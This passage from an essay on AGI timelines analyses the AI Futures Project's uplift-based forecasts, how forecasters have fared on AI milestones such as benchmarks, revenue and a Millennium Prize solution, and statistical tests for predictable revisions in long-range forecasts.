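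The simple form of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If u is the uplift today, U the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives and d the doubling time, then

months remaining = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. This gives 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months from August 2026. Each of the other rows changes one number, using a value from the update.

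| Assumption | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 1.2 today | May 2029 |
| Uplift is 4 today | September 2027 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | September 2028 |

The value of 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study. METR believes this range was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. The value of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's employees, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The evidence on today's uplift alone therefore leaves a range of about 20 months in the forecast.

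Kokotajlo read the Anthropic surveys as suggesting a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but he lengthened it to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. That adjustment is sensible for one forecaster, but anyone who later averages Kokotajlo's date with Lifland's will count part of Lifland's opinion twice.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date "independently", and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gives it, because he chose the uncertain inputs for all three methods and all three use the same model of how fast computing power and algorithms improve. According to the update, its authors may have leaned unconsciously toward their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's output before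 setting his uplift parameters.

The authors then adjust the model's output by hand:

- Kokotajlo moves the Automated Coder one month earlier, because progress at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* would put it in mid-2027.
- Lifland moves it later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had done the same in 2025, when the model's median for a similar milestone was December 2028 and his own was 2030, and he now thinks his own looks more right.
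- Brendan Halstead lowers the model's 70% chance by January 2030 to 60%, and its figure of nearly 90% by January 2035 to 80%.

Lifland's and Halstead's corrections do the opposite of extremizing, and they are reasonable because the model keeps turning out to have errors. For example, until recently it left out the time needed to retrain AI models with new algorithms, which made the last stretch of progress look too fast.

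Since August, the dates have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Earlier dates were inconsistent on this point. Someone who sees a 20% chance that restrictions delay the Automated Coder past 2030 would have to lower Halstead's 60% probability by January 2030 to 48%.

Readers have also questioned the uplift target. One wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that the milestone could arrive well before uplift reaches 32, if programmers' gains level off while managers start giving work directly to AI. The same reader added that the best programmers could instead be far past 32 before any manager is ready to rely on AI alone. In either case, even a perfect forecast of uplift would not show when the milestone will arrive.

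Another reader pointed out that in August, Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was less than two and a half years away, yet his forecasts and Lifland's had not converged. Lifland replied that the ratio between their remaining times, which had grown, is a poor measure, but he agreed that the situation was "somewhat concerning". The project publishes the authors' forecasts separately, which is better than pooling them because a single averaged date would have hidden the disagreement over the 125-year horizon.

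### Agreement that proves little

Language models have so far played only a small part in published AGI forecasts. In the summer of 2024, Davide, Torre and colleagues asked 16 of them how likely AGI was by late 2030 (*AI Predicts AGI*, 2024). The prompt described AGI as intelligence comparable to a human's across a wide range of tasks. To qualify, an AI would also have to win a journalism prize under a pen name, discover an unexpected cancer treatment with colleagues who don't know it is an AI, and run a multinational company for a year with record profits.

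The answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%, with a mean of 15.7% and a median of 12.25%. The abstract lists GPT-4o's answer as the highest, but in the paper's detailed results the highest came from pplx-70b-online, a model from the search company Perplexity, and GPT-4o's was 45%. Davide and colleagues compared the median with the 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and wrote in the abstract that the two "closely align".

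The survey's and the models' forecasts are for different years. The survey's curve reaches 20% in 2031, so its value for late 2030 is about 17%, and the models were less optimistic than the researchers. Davide and colleagues write that comparing the two "would not even be appropriate", because the models and the researchers had different instructions.

The prompt also supplied a base rate of 1%, and most of the models started from it and adjusted upward. Moving from 1% to their median of 12.25% multiplies the odds by about 14. If the prompt had supplied 5% and the models had multiplied the odds by the same factor, their median would have been 42%. The researchers' choice of base rate may therefore explain the apparent agreement better than the models' information about AI does.

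Each model next graded all 16 forecasts, including its own, from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as the clarity of the reasoning, the use of historical comparisons and the choice of statistical model. The average grade was 4.2, and the graders were fairly consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.79 (1 means perfect agreement). No criterion measured accuracy, which nobody could have checked, so a high grade meant only that a forecast was well presented. The top grade went to pplx-70b-online, which gave the highest probability, almost four times the median.

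Davide and colleagues also searched for weights that would bring the models' combined forecast closer to the experts'. Because they chose the weights to match the survey, the match isn't evidence that either forecast is right. Even without this tuning, agreement would be weak evidence, because the models' training data included human forecasts. The output of seven of the 16 models included earlier predictions, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029. Models trained on opinions similar to the experts' could agree with the survey even if it were twenty years off.

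Newer systems face the same problem. Astral Codex Ten asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the frequency of colds would halve by 2040. It searched 212 sources and answered 7%, while Preseen's system gave 8.8%. The essay rightly questions whether either number is true, since two systems that search the same web could easily share a mistake. Nobody seems to have repeated the AGI panel with the far stronger models of 2026. A useful version would leave out the base rate, ask for the probability that AGI arrives by each year, and block access to existing timelines.

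### Reviews that decline to average

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, but that many experts expect it to take much longer. It doesn't combine their forecasts into one number because each group has a different weakness. Company leaders know most about the next generation of AI but have an incentive to hype it. Published researchers understand the technology but not necessarily forecasting. The forecasting groups are either unusually interested in AI or don't know enough about it.

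The review does list the year by which each group gave AGI a 25% chance, so the missing average is easy to calculate:

| Group | Forecast made | 25% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | 2027 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | 2029 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | 2032 |
| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2047 |

The mean of the five forecasts is 2032 and the median is 2029. Without the superforecasters, a group of 33 people who answered before the release of ChatGPT, the mean is 2028 or 2029. The average therefore depends mostly on how much weight is given to that one older forecast.

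Forecasts can differ widely even when they use the same definition of AGI. Metaculus and the 2022 superforecasters answered the same question, according to 80,000 Hours, but their dates are twenty years apart. Some of the gap reflects the three years between the forecasts, and some reflects who took part. A pooled forecast needs inputs that were made at about the same time and that predict roughly the same event, but the published combinations seldom meet both conditions.

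Sarma and colleagues, in their review for the research organisation RAND, go further and decline to give any central date because "such precision would be misleading". They cite the lack of a track record and note that people in the same organisation with the same data still reach very different conclusions. They would rather know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, which an average doesn't show. They think officials should use AGI forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios, preparing for plausible and serious cases without first agreeing on how likely they are.

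They do treat one kind of agreement as evidence. Surveys, markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues think that the consistency across "independent methods" strengthens the signal. The methods are not very independent, though, since everyone involved watched the same AI systems improve. The shared movement is good evidence that AI progress surprised people, and weaker evidence for any particular date. (Language models also wrote most of the RAND review's first drafts, and the researchers watched for blind spots that the models might share.)

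There is a strong case against averaging forecasts of different events, but anyone who bases a decision on several of them still has to weigh them. An official who reads five forecasts and then sets a budget has combined them informally, without recording how. The weights matter only for some decisions. The five human forecasts in Epoch AI's review put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 12%, 15%, 24%, 28% and 29%. A precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking at any probability above 10%, so it is justified under all five forecasts and no average is needed. If it costs a fifth of the loss, it is justified under only three, and the official has to decide which sources to trust.

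## How forecasts of AI milestones have turned out

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but many narrower forecasts about AI have reached their deadlines. Since 2021, most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and superforecasters have usually been further off than AI experts. There are important exceptions, and a single mistaken assumption can make many forecasts wrong.

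### Early predictions and the first surveys

In *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to both non-experts' predictions and older predictions that had already failed.

The AI Impacts survey of 2016 also covered 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high school history essay. Alexander graded these forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023 and found no consistent bias. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later, though the dates in his table show that at least eight came later.

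The survey was right about the overall amount of progress but much less reliable about particular skills. The survey's median dates implied that AI would reach 11 of the 32 milestones by 2023. AI did reach 11, but only five of them were among the 11 expected. It could write simple Python programs and answer open-ended factual questions about four years earlier than forecast, but it still couldn't beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds*, which the experts had expected by 2020.

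The same respondents expected progress in mathematics to be far slower than it was. Their median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, but Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, about forty years earlier.

AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022, with worse results. When Alexander graded the survey in 2023, he found that nine milestones had come earlier than the new medians and none had come later or on time. This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because the earliest median was 2024, so any milestone AI had already reached was bound to count as early.

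Respondents had given less than a 10% chance of such an early date for eight of the nine milestones. Some milestones had already happened before the survey. An AI called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 did not expect AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey, though the median forecasts for them had been four to ten years.

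Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. If so, their dates would move one year later with each year that passes. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical milestone date moved three years later, half the shift that this habit alone would produce. Someone who habitually answers "about six years" will seem well informed if the event happens in six years but ignorant if it happens in three months, so the good results from 2016 may be partly due to luck.

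### The 2022 tournament

People skilled at forecasting other subjects have also underestimated AI progress. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran contests on forecasting AI benchmark scores. According to Sarma and colleagues, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, with the superforecasters from the platform Hypermind furthest off. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still expected slower progress than occurred. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated.

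The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats, and tried to persuade each other. They made their final changes by 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. The results on AI stand out. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

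| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the chances of a result at least that good, a calibrated forecaster's numbers would be spread evenly from 0% to 100% over many questions. The superforecasters gave 20.1% or less to all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do that about once in 600 times (0.201⁴). But the same language models produced most of these results. If the four outcomes always moved together, they would count as a single surprise, which a calibrated forecaster would see about once in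 five times. The true figure is somewhere between the two. For the experts, the same calculation gives a range from once in 28 times to almost once in two, so the evidence that they were miscalibrated is much weaker.

The forecasters were too optimistic about clean energy. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A general habit of expecting little change can't explain both these errors and the forecasters' underestimates of AI progress.

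Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, which is roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. There was weak evidence that the median forecast was more accurate than predicting no change, but it was not more accurate than extending the current trend.

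That gain covers all subjects. Both groups' forecasts for the Olympiad were far too low, and a linear pool of them gives a 5.5% chance of gold. Its Brier score is 0.89, between the superforecasters' 0.95 and the experts' 0.84.

The tournament's superforecasters also gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI", while its nine AI experts gave 2046 (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Metaculus forecasts at the time were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. The tournament's question was harder than the Metaculus question on weakly general AI and easier than the one on general AI, because it replaced the latter's model-car task with an Atari game.

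Some of the superforecasters' longer-range answers were inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only 3% by 2100. The probability for 2100 should be at least as high, because any such growth by 2070 would also count by 2100. The gap is small, but it suggests that superforecasters thought less carefully about these distant events than they do about events a month away.

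### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Todd's scoring in October 2026 relies mainly on forecasts from LEAP, which he joined in August 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results of a useful comparison, a survey by the website AI Digest that collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. The respondents came largely from AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

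FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming, SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, and Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Milestone | Forecast | Group | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | LEAP experts, 2025 | 94% by September 2026 | Passed over three years early |
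| FrontierMath | 40% by end of 2025 | AI Digest | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | 53% by end of 2025 | At least 30 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% by end of 2025 | AI Digest | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench | 62% by end of 2025 | AI Digest | 82% | 20 points too low |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Still open |
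| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 | Passed at least five months early |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion by end of 2025 | AI Digest | $30.4 billion | 47% too low |
| US work hours assisted by AI | 4% by end of 2025 | Most LEAP panelists | 5.7% | 1.7 points too low |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | Median of about 2054 | AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 | About 28 years too late |
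| AI solves or substantially helps to solve one | 10% by 2027 | LEAP experts, 2025 | September 2026 | Brier score of 0.81 |

The table supports Todd's conclusion that most forecasts were too slow, but several rows need qualifying.

The FrontierMath forecasts and the latest score don't refer to quite the same test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page reports an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had caused a correct answer to count as wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version, so some of the jump to 94% may come from the corrections. The forecasts were still too slow, because a model has solved nearly all of the corrected problems, and only 23% of experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* had a median forecast of at least 90% by 2030.

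Todd writes that most people expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI got there in April. However, the result METR published on 8 May, three hours and six minutes, exceeded the public's median forecast in LEAP's data (three hours) but not the experts' (3.4 hours) or the superforecasters' (3.5 hours). Those two forecasts were probably still too low, because more than seven months of 2026 remained.

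The result for work hours depends even more on the starting point. The Forecasting Research Institute showed its panelists an estimate that AI assisted 2% of US work hours in 2024. A later version of the same study raised the estimate to 4.1%. Panelists who forecast 4% by the end of 2025 underestimated the share, which reached 5.7%. But they overestimated its growth, because they expected it to double and it rose by 39% from the revised estimate.

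AI Digest's survey also gave respondents an old baseline for revenue. It put the three companies' combined annualised revenue at $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's figure from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The old figure therefore accounts for roughly two-fifths of the error, and unexpectedly fast growth for the rest.

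### The Millennium Prize forecasts

The seven Millennium Prize problems are mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Only one had been solved when LEAP's experts forecast in August and September 2025 whether AI would solve another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) report gives their median probabilities as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar numbers. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters still put the chance of it happening that year at 5%, and in September OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

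The written explanations from LEAP's panelists show why many of them were wrong. Several pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. Others argued that competition mathematics uses known techniques, while a Millennium problem needs new concepts that language models couldn't produce. The more optimistic panelists cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. A different company produced a solution about 20 months after his statement.

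Several panelists gave low forecasts partly because the prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. They thought this made a Yes by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. The Brier score of 0.81 therefore overstates how badly they judged the technology.

The AI researchers' median of 2054 was much worse. LEAP's experts answered about nine months later, and linear interpolation between their forecasts for 2030 and 2040 gives a 50% chance by around 2037. LEAP's question also counted substantial help from AI, which makes an earlier date more likely. But some of the 17-year difference probably comes from who answered and how they gave their answers, as with the surveys' AGI dates.

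Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and he thought AI might need much longer to move from hard problems with known answers to new ideas. Many people who forecast a late date for AGI expect a similar delay between doing well on tests and doing original work. The delay turned out to be short in mathematics, but proofs are unusually easy to check, so it may be longer in subjects where nobody can quickly tell a good idea from a bad one.

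### Metaculus on AI questions

Metaculus did well in Steinhardt's contests, but its overall record is weaker on AI than on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, who compared Metaculus forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, including 56 about AI, with Laplace's rule of succession. Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points across all questions and by 0.88 on AI questions.

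By these numbers, the improvement on AI is about 70% as big, though Alexander describes it as "only about half as big". He notes that the AI questions may have been harder. The record shows that the community knows something about AI. But it covers only 56 AI questions, mostly about events a year or so away, so it is little help in judging whether the site's AGI dates are too early or too late.

### Grading *AI 2027*

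The *AI 2027* scenario forecast much faster progress than any of these medians, and it came closer on several measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated the pace of each quantity relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means it took twice as long as in the scenario.

In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. The components varied widely:

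- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

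The last item leaves much room for judgment, since the prediction was either slightly slow or much too fast depending on the curve chosen. The overall pace also depends on the averaging method. It was 58% to 66% with each category weighted equally, 75% as a plain average of all the individual predictions, and 84% as their median.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70% to 90% by August 2026. The estimate no longer included some old predictions, among them the benchmark scores for mid-2025. SWE-bench was one of the slowest items, so dropping it would raise the average, and part of the increase since February may come from the shorter list.

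By August 2026, events had moved at 80% of the pace in a scenario published sixteen months earlier, leaving the world about three months behind it. That is impressive for such a detailed forecast, even allowing for the fact that its authors graded it themselves. They were most wrong about public attention to AI, which had not risen on the survey measure they chose. The Chinese government also had not merged the country's leading AI projects, which it does in the scenario.

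Even this scenario was too slow on one measure, the earnings of the largest AI company. It put them at $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

### Predictions that came too early

Many well-known predictions have failed in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, of which four missed:

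- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The one prediction that came true was a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The site deliberately chooses the loudest claims, so its 20% hit rate doesn't measure how accurate AI company leaders are in general. Todd thinks these leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

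*2025 in AI predictions* includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.36. LEAP's experts, who gave 10% by the end of 2027, score 0.81 if the September 2026 solution counts. The deadlines differ, but McLau missed by only nine months, and a reader planning for a date between the two deadlines would have done better with his forecast.

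Some cautious forecasts also held up. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026, and there has been none. This was easy to predict because economies rarely change quickly in a year or two, but anyone who assumed that economic disruption would keep pace with benchmark scores would have been wrong. AI Digest's respondents similarly overestimated AI's political importance. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did.

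### Whether everyone was too slow

AI Digest's survey is the best evidence that forecasts of AI progress don't always err in the same direction. On its five benchmarks, the median forecast was nearly exact for two, too low for two and too high for one. About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals. Across the seven questions with intervals, an average of 77% contained the outcome, close to the ideal of 80%. The share was lowest for the revenue question, at 58%.

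These respondents expected rapid progress, which helps explain why they did better than LEAP's panelists. Luck also played a part. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The overall median of 40% was nearly perfect because these errors offset each other.

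The timing of Todd's scoring also favours his conclusion, for the same reason that backtests on AI milestones favour fast forecasts. He wrote in October 2026, and many of the forecasts he discussed were for the end of 2026 or 2030. Before those deadlines, only forecasts that were too slow can be proved wrong. LEAP's experts also predicted that by 2030 AI would use 7% of US electricity and self-driving cars would provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. If either prediction is too high, we won't know until 2030. AI Digest avoided this problem because all its questions had the same deadline, and its errors included forecasts that were too high and forecasts that were too low.

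The choice of questions also affects the results. People write forecasting questions about things they expect to change soon, and they prefer new benchmarks on which AI still scores badly. A score that starts at 2% can rise much further than it can fall. The 2016 survey covered a wider range of tasks, including games, robotics and language, and its early misses went in both directions. Setting a very high threshold can tilt the results the other way. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved No, and would have done so even if AI had scored twice what most people expected.

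Measuring errors in percentage points can also make a small mistake about timing look large. Suppose the odds that AI solves a benchmark problem double every three months. After three months, a score of 2% becomes almost 4%, but a score of 40% becomes 57%. A forecast that is three months late is therefore off by about 2 points in the first case and 17 in the second. Todd says he didn't fully appreciate this in early 2025.

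Misses share a cause, which is the largest problem with counting them. Todd attributes many of his errors to a single judgment. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new trends. The faster trend continued, and his forecasts for mathematics and programming were both too low. If the errors on ten such questions had a correlation of 0.7, they would provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent errors.

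Separate periods provide better evidence than separate benchmarks. Superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress in Steinhardt's contests from 2021, in the 2022 tournament and on LEAP in 2025. Forecasters who were equally likely to err in either direction each time would still err the same way in all three periods a quarter of the time, so the direction of the errors is not conclusive by itself. The size of the errors strengthens the case for bias, especially the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave to an Olympiad gold.

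Researchers disagree about whether AI is unusually hard to forecast. Alexander calls it a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere fail, but he reports that some experts deny there is a special problem. Their position is reasonable for the 2025 forecasts. A careful forecaster who saw two plausible trends and gave weight to both would have underestimated progress if the faster one continued, even with a sound method. The position is harder to defend for superforecasters, who had seen AI beat their expectations in earlier contests and still underestimated progress.

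LEAP's data only partly support Todd's view that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. The public clearly expected slower progress than the experts on FrontierMath, with a median forecast of 50% by 2030 against the experts' 75%. But LEAP's superforecasters mostly agreed with its experts. They gave similar odds on the Millennium problems and expected a slightly longer METR time horizon. The evidence that superforecasters do worse than AI experts comes mainly from the earlier contests, and superforecasters may have learned from those.

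The best-supported conclusion about weighting forecasts is that a good record in geopolitics does not justify giving superforecasters extra weight on AI capabilities. Forecasts that extend recent trends have also been hard to beat. Even the pooled forecast of the 2022 participants did not beat them, and Epoch AI suggests that forecasters missed by a lot on Cybench partly because some judged the test by how hard it looked and ignored how fast scores were rising.

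The track record so far does not show that the people with the earliest AGI dates are probably right. In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others but were no more accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, though a difference that large would arise by chance 39% of the time. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, including risk from AI.

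The resolved milestones also don't settle the disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much evidence they think benchmark scores provide about progress towards AGI.

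## Checking long-range forecasts before the event

Questions about AI milestones resolve every few months, but the question of when AGI will arrive resolves only once. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 and another gives it 30%. If it does arrive by then, someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now think there is only a 70% chance that the first had the better estimate. Adding more forecasters wouldn't help, because the same event would settle all their forecasts.

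Sarma and colleagues also see no empirical basis for deciding how to weight AI researchers' knowledge of the subject against superforecasters' skill at forecasting. Some mistakes are still detectable long before AGI arrives, because forecasters may revise their probabilities in a predictable direction or give answers that contradict each other.

### Predictable revisions

A forecaster who expects to raise their probability of "AGI by 2035" next year should raise it now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

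Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this principle into a test. If πₜ is the probability at time t, they define

movement = Σ(πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)²

uncertainty = πₜ(1 − πₜ)

For a forecaster who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives. Over a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2πₜ − 1)(πₜ − πₜ₊₁). The expected value of this product is zero because, at time t, the expected value of πₜ₊₁ is πₜ.

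For example, a forecaster at 30% expects next year's evidence to move them to 50% or 10%, with equal probability. The movement is 0.2² = 0.04 in both cases. Uncertainty starts at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and becomes 0.25 or 0.09, which average 0.17, so the expected fall is 0.04. A forecaster who goes from 30% to 50% and back to 30% has a movement of 0.08 and no fall in uncertainty. That can happen once by chance, but a forecaster who does it repeatedly is overreacting.

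Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices on the sports betting exchange Betfair passed the test after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

The quartiles of the Metaculus question on general AI allow a rough version of the test. Straight lines between the quartiles give these probabilities:

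| Metaculus page as of | General AI by March 2029 | General AI by June 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 27% | 50% |
| 20 June 2026 | 25% | 51% |
| 26 October 2026 | 34% | 61% |
| **Movement** | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| **Fall in uncertainty** | −0.027 | 0.012 |

For March 2029, the forecasters moved and became less certain, which would be a bad sign if it kept happening. For June 2033, the movement and the drop in uncertainty nearly match. Neither result means much, because a single series fails the test only if it moves enormously. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a forecast starting at 50% has total movement above 2.69 less than 5% of the time. It would have to swing between 25% and 75% about eleven times to move that much.

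The test is also poor at detecting slow drift in one direction, the problem people usually suspect in AGI forecasts. Suppose a forecaster raises a probability from 20% to 80% in twenty steps of three percentage points. The total movement is only 20 × 0.03² = 0.018, and uncertainty is the same at the end as at the start. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 before relying on the usual significance test, so this drift would go unnoticed.

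A forecaster who starts at probability a and updates correctly will reach a higher probability b at most a/b of the time. For example, if Metaculus users in 2020 had given general AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, the chance of their forecast later rising to 50% should have been at most one in five. Such a rise would be surprising, but it wouldn't prove that they had made a mistake.

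Some drift in a forecast is also correct. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, with the same chance each year if it has not already arrived. After one year without AGI, the chance that it will arrive by the original deadline falls to 46%, and it keeps falling until AGI arrives or the deadline passes. A steady rise in the probability needs more explanation than a slow decline, because the passage of time without AGI lowers the probability on its own.

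### Whether AGI forecasts have drifted

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* covers people who gave at least two dated forecasts between 2023 and April 2026. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 many moved them later, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again.

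This record is evidence against a steady drift in one direction. Extrapolating the revisions of 2023 and 2024 would have given the wrong direction for 2025, and extrapolating those of 2025 would have given the wrong direction for early 2026. The essay's author had to guess some of the intervals and treated similar definitions of AGI as the same, so the directions of the revisions are more reliable than their sizes.

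The forecasters who revised their dates together were reacting to the same news, so their revisions don't count as many separate tests. In April 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier partly because Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, which other forecasters had also seen. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced this to one year.

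A real drift in forecasts could come from forecasters reacting too little to big news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If ChatGPT's release should have raised a forecaster's probability of AGI by a given date from 20% to 50% but raised it only to 30%, later revisions would tend to be upward even without further surprises. Forecasters may also revise too much after each small benchmark result. Nobody has shown that either pattern explains the published AGI dates.

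### Why a moving median year is weak evidence

A change of several years in someone's AGI date doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was careless, though people often treat it as proof. The rule against predictable revisions applies to probabilities, and a median year can move a long way when probabilities hardly change. In the Metaculus example, the median moved 31 months earlier over a year, while the chance of general AI by June 2033 rose by 11 points.

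The effect is larger when the probability is split between two scenarios. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive either between 2028 and 2032 or between 2050 and 2070, with each date in a range equally likely. Raising the chance of the early scenario from 45% to 55% moves the median from 2051 to 2031. Someone who saw only the median in a headline would see a twenty-year change, although the forecaster had made a modest ten-point revision.

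A forecaster's median date for AGI can move in a predictable direction without the forecaster making a mistake. Someone who always gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next year has a median 6.6 years away. Each year without AGI moves the median date one year later, although the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

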